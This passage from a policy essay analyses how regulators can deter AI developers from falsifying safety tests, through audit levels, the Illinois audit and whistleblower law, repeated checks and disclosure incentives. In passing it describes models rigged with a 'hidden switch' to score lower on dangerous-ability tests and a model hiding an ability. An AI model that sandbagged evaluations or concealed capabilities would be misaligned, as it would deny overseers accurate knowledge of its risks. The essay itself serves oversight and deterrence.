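A regulator can also change the test. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test when the tested party can secretly falsify its result at a cost. This cost rises with the size of the falsification and can include expected fines and damage to the party's reputation.

Suppose a regulator wants to approve only models that deserve a safety score of at least 80 out of 100. Approval is worth $50 million to a developer, and inflating the score costs $5 million a point, so no developer will pay for more than 10 points. If the pass mark is 80, the developer of a model that deserves 71 can inflate its score enough to pass. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 90, a model that deserves 79 would need 11 extra points, which would cost $55 million, more than approval is worth. A model that deserves 85 can still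 pass if its developer pays for five points. With the higher pass mark, all models that deserve 80 or more are approved and no others, but those that deserve less than 90 pass only if their developers inflate their scores.

Now suppose that inflating the score costs only $2 million a point. Developers would pay for up to 25 points, so the pass mark would have to be 105, which is impossible. If poor models are not too common, the best test guarantees approval only at a score of 100 and approves some lower scores by lottery. A model that deserves 79 gets a 16% chance of approval, worth $8 million on average. Faking a score of 100 would cost its developer $42 million, leaving it with the same $8 million, so it has no reason to cheat. If falsification is cheaper still, the best test must reject some models with perfect scores. If falsification is free, no test of this kind gives the regulator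 any information.

Raising the cost of faking results helps the regulator, up to the point where the test approves exactly the right models. It can also help developers on average, because when faking is very cheap, a good result is weak evidence and the regulator has to reject many good models.

A safety regulator could not openly approve dangerous models by lottery or rely on honest companies to fake their scores. The useful lesson is to leave a margin between the test's threshold and the level that matters. In a test of dangerous abilities, developers want low scores, so the trigger would be set well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

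A margin works only if large falsifications cost more than small ones, which may not be true for AI. Once a developer has built a hidden switch, making a model score 30 points lower may cost no more than making it score 5 points lower. A fine that grew with the gap between the model's behaviour in the test and in use would make larger falsifications cost more.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a regulator that can see how much falsification took place and trust a good score less when there was more of it. This works best with a range of grades rather than pass or fail, and it helps most when falsification is cheap. Methods that detect a gap between test and use are therefore most valuable where fines are low.

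### How much assurance an audit gives

An audit can raise the chance of detection, but this deters evasion only if the penalty is large enough. In the opening example, raising the chance from 5% to 10% doubles the expected cost of a $600 million fine from $30 million to $60 million, which makes honest testing the cheaper choice. With a $1 million fine, the same increase in detection adds only $50,000 to the expected cost.

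*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far people can rely on an audit. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can find | Estimated cost | Feasible when, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; mostly questions to the model | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in documents; no intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
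| 2, moderate | Months; some internal access, records and interviews | Negligence and selective reporting; no sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even by a determined and well-funded developer | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

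Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level would reliably catch a developer that set out to deceive its auditor. Two other levels might, but they depend on early investment in research and trials. Money should not be the main obstacle for a large developer, since even $5 million a year is 0.025% of $20 billion in revenue.

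An audit of one product can also be accurate and still mislead. A company might have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier internal model that the auditor never sees. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its computing hardware, because unexplained computing could point to an undisclosed model. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, which would remove one advantage of withholding evidence.

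### Illinois's audit duty

Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028. The California and New York laws have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work, and compares it with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

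The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

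These rules leave in place most of what went wrong in Gujarat. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the report. The audit provisions do not create a central fund or require anyone to repeat the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may expect future work to depend on favourable findings even when its current fee does not. They want the industry to move away from having companies pay their own auditors, and propose a body to oversee auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

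They also suggest that auditors avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap this at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. With so few frontier developers, an auditor that works only in this field would struggle to stay below that cap, so it might need other kinds of client or a higher limit.

The Illinois audit is also narrow. It checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, most of which concern a safety framework that the developer writes itself. If the framework makes vague promises, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the company had kept them. Virginia may go further, since DLA Piper reports that a new law there directs officials to study a system of independent verification organisations.

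### Employees who know

Employees may be the cheapest way to detect deception, because a developer can rarely build and maintain one without several of them knowing. If nine people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 8.6% chance that at least one will, just above the chance of detection needed for the $600 million fine to make honest testing cheaper. Employees' decisions aren't really independent, since they share managers and friends and often own shares in the company. But a developer can't be sure which current or former employees will talk, or when.

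Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who tell the authorities or certain people within the company about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Officers and directors see these reports at least quarterly, except those that accuse them personally. The state's general Whistleblower Act still applies to employees this protection doesn't cover.

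California has similar protections, and Wilson Sonsini notes that employees there can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. New York's RAISE Act has no such protections, according to DLA Piper.

People may not risk their careers even if they are protected from dismissal, so Brundage and colleagues include rewards for whistleblowers at their highest level of assurance. If the reward were a tenth of the fine, a $1 million fine would bring the whistleblower $100,000, which many AI engineers earn in a few months, while a $600 million fine would bring $60 million. Large rewards could also attract weak or false accusations, and the regulator would need staff to sort through them.

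### Checks after release

Repeated checks are more likely to expose a deception than a single check. If each quarterly check has a 3% chance of exposing it, 12 checks over three years have about a 31% chance, assuming the checks are independent. A switch that escapes one set of questions will probably escape the same set next quarter, so a regulator should vary its methods.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each new release or serious incident as it happens, and monitor the model's live behaviour continuously. Each audit conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse or weaken if these changed materially. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count.

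They also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. Together, the two ideas could create a fast penalty. A developer that lost its certificate might lose sales within weeks, whereas a fine could take years of investigation and appeals.

Incident reports give regulators another source of evidence. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the state does not rely entirely on developers.

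### Formality, silence and conflicting rules

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can become a "checkbox exercise". Under Gujarat's old system, for example, the regulator thought the audit reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. An empty audit can be worse than none if it reassures customers. Re-checking a random sample of audits is a direct remedy, and in Gujarat it was affordable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the total extra cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on pollution controls, compared with benefits of about $7,300.

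Heavy penalties can also discourage disclosure. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has been hiding an ability. If it faces a $600 million fine whether it reports this or somebody else finds out, silence is cheaper unless discovery is certain. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is $60 million, so the developer has a financial reason to report only if the penalty for reporting is lower. A regulator therefore needs to cut the fine sharply for developers that come forward. Otherwise, high fines may lead companies to avoid the tests that would reveal a problem, or not to write down the results.

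Illinois reduces this danger a little. Its ban on misleading statements doesn't cover those a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

Differences between jurisdictions add to the cost of honest testing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. A developer may have to pay to prepare similar documents several times, which does not help detect evasion. In Illinois, a developer can avoid this duplication by complying with a federal law or guidance document instead, if the state designates one with equivalent or stricter rules on incident reporting and audits.

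Uneven penalties across jurisdictions matter less for deterrence, because a developer that sells the same model everywhere has to consider the largest fine it could face. The EU's maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, so it could discourage an American company from cheating on a test if the company also gives the results to European regulators. The fine gives little protection against a model the company uses only in the United States.
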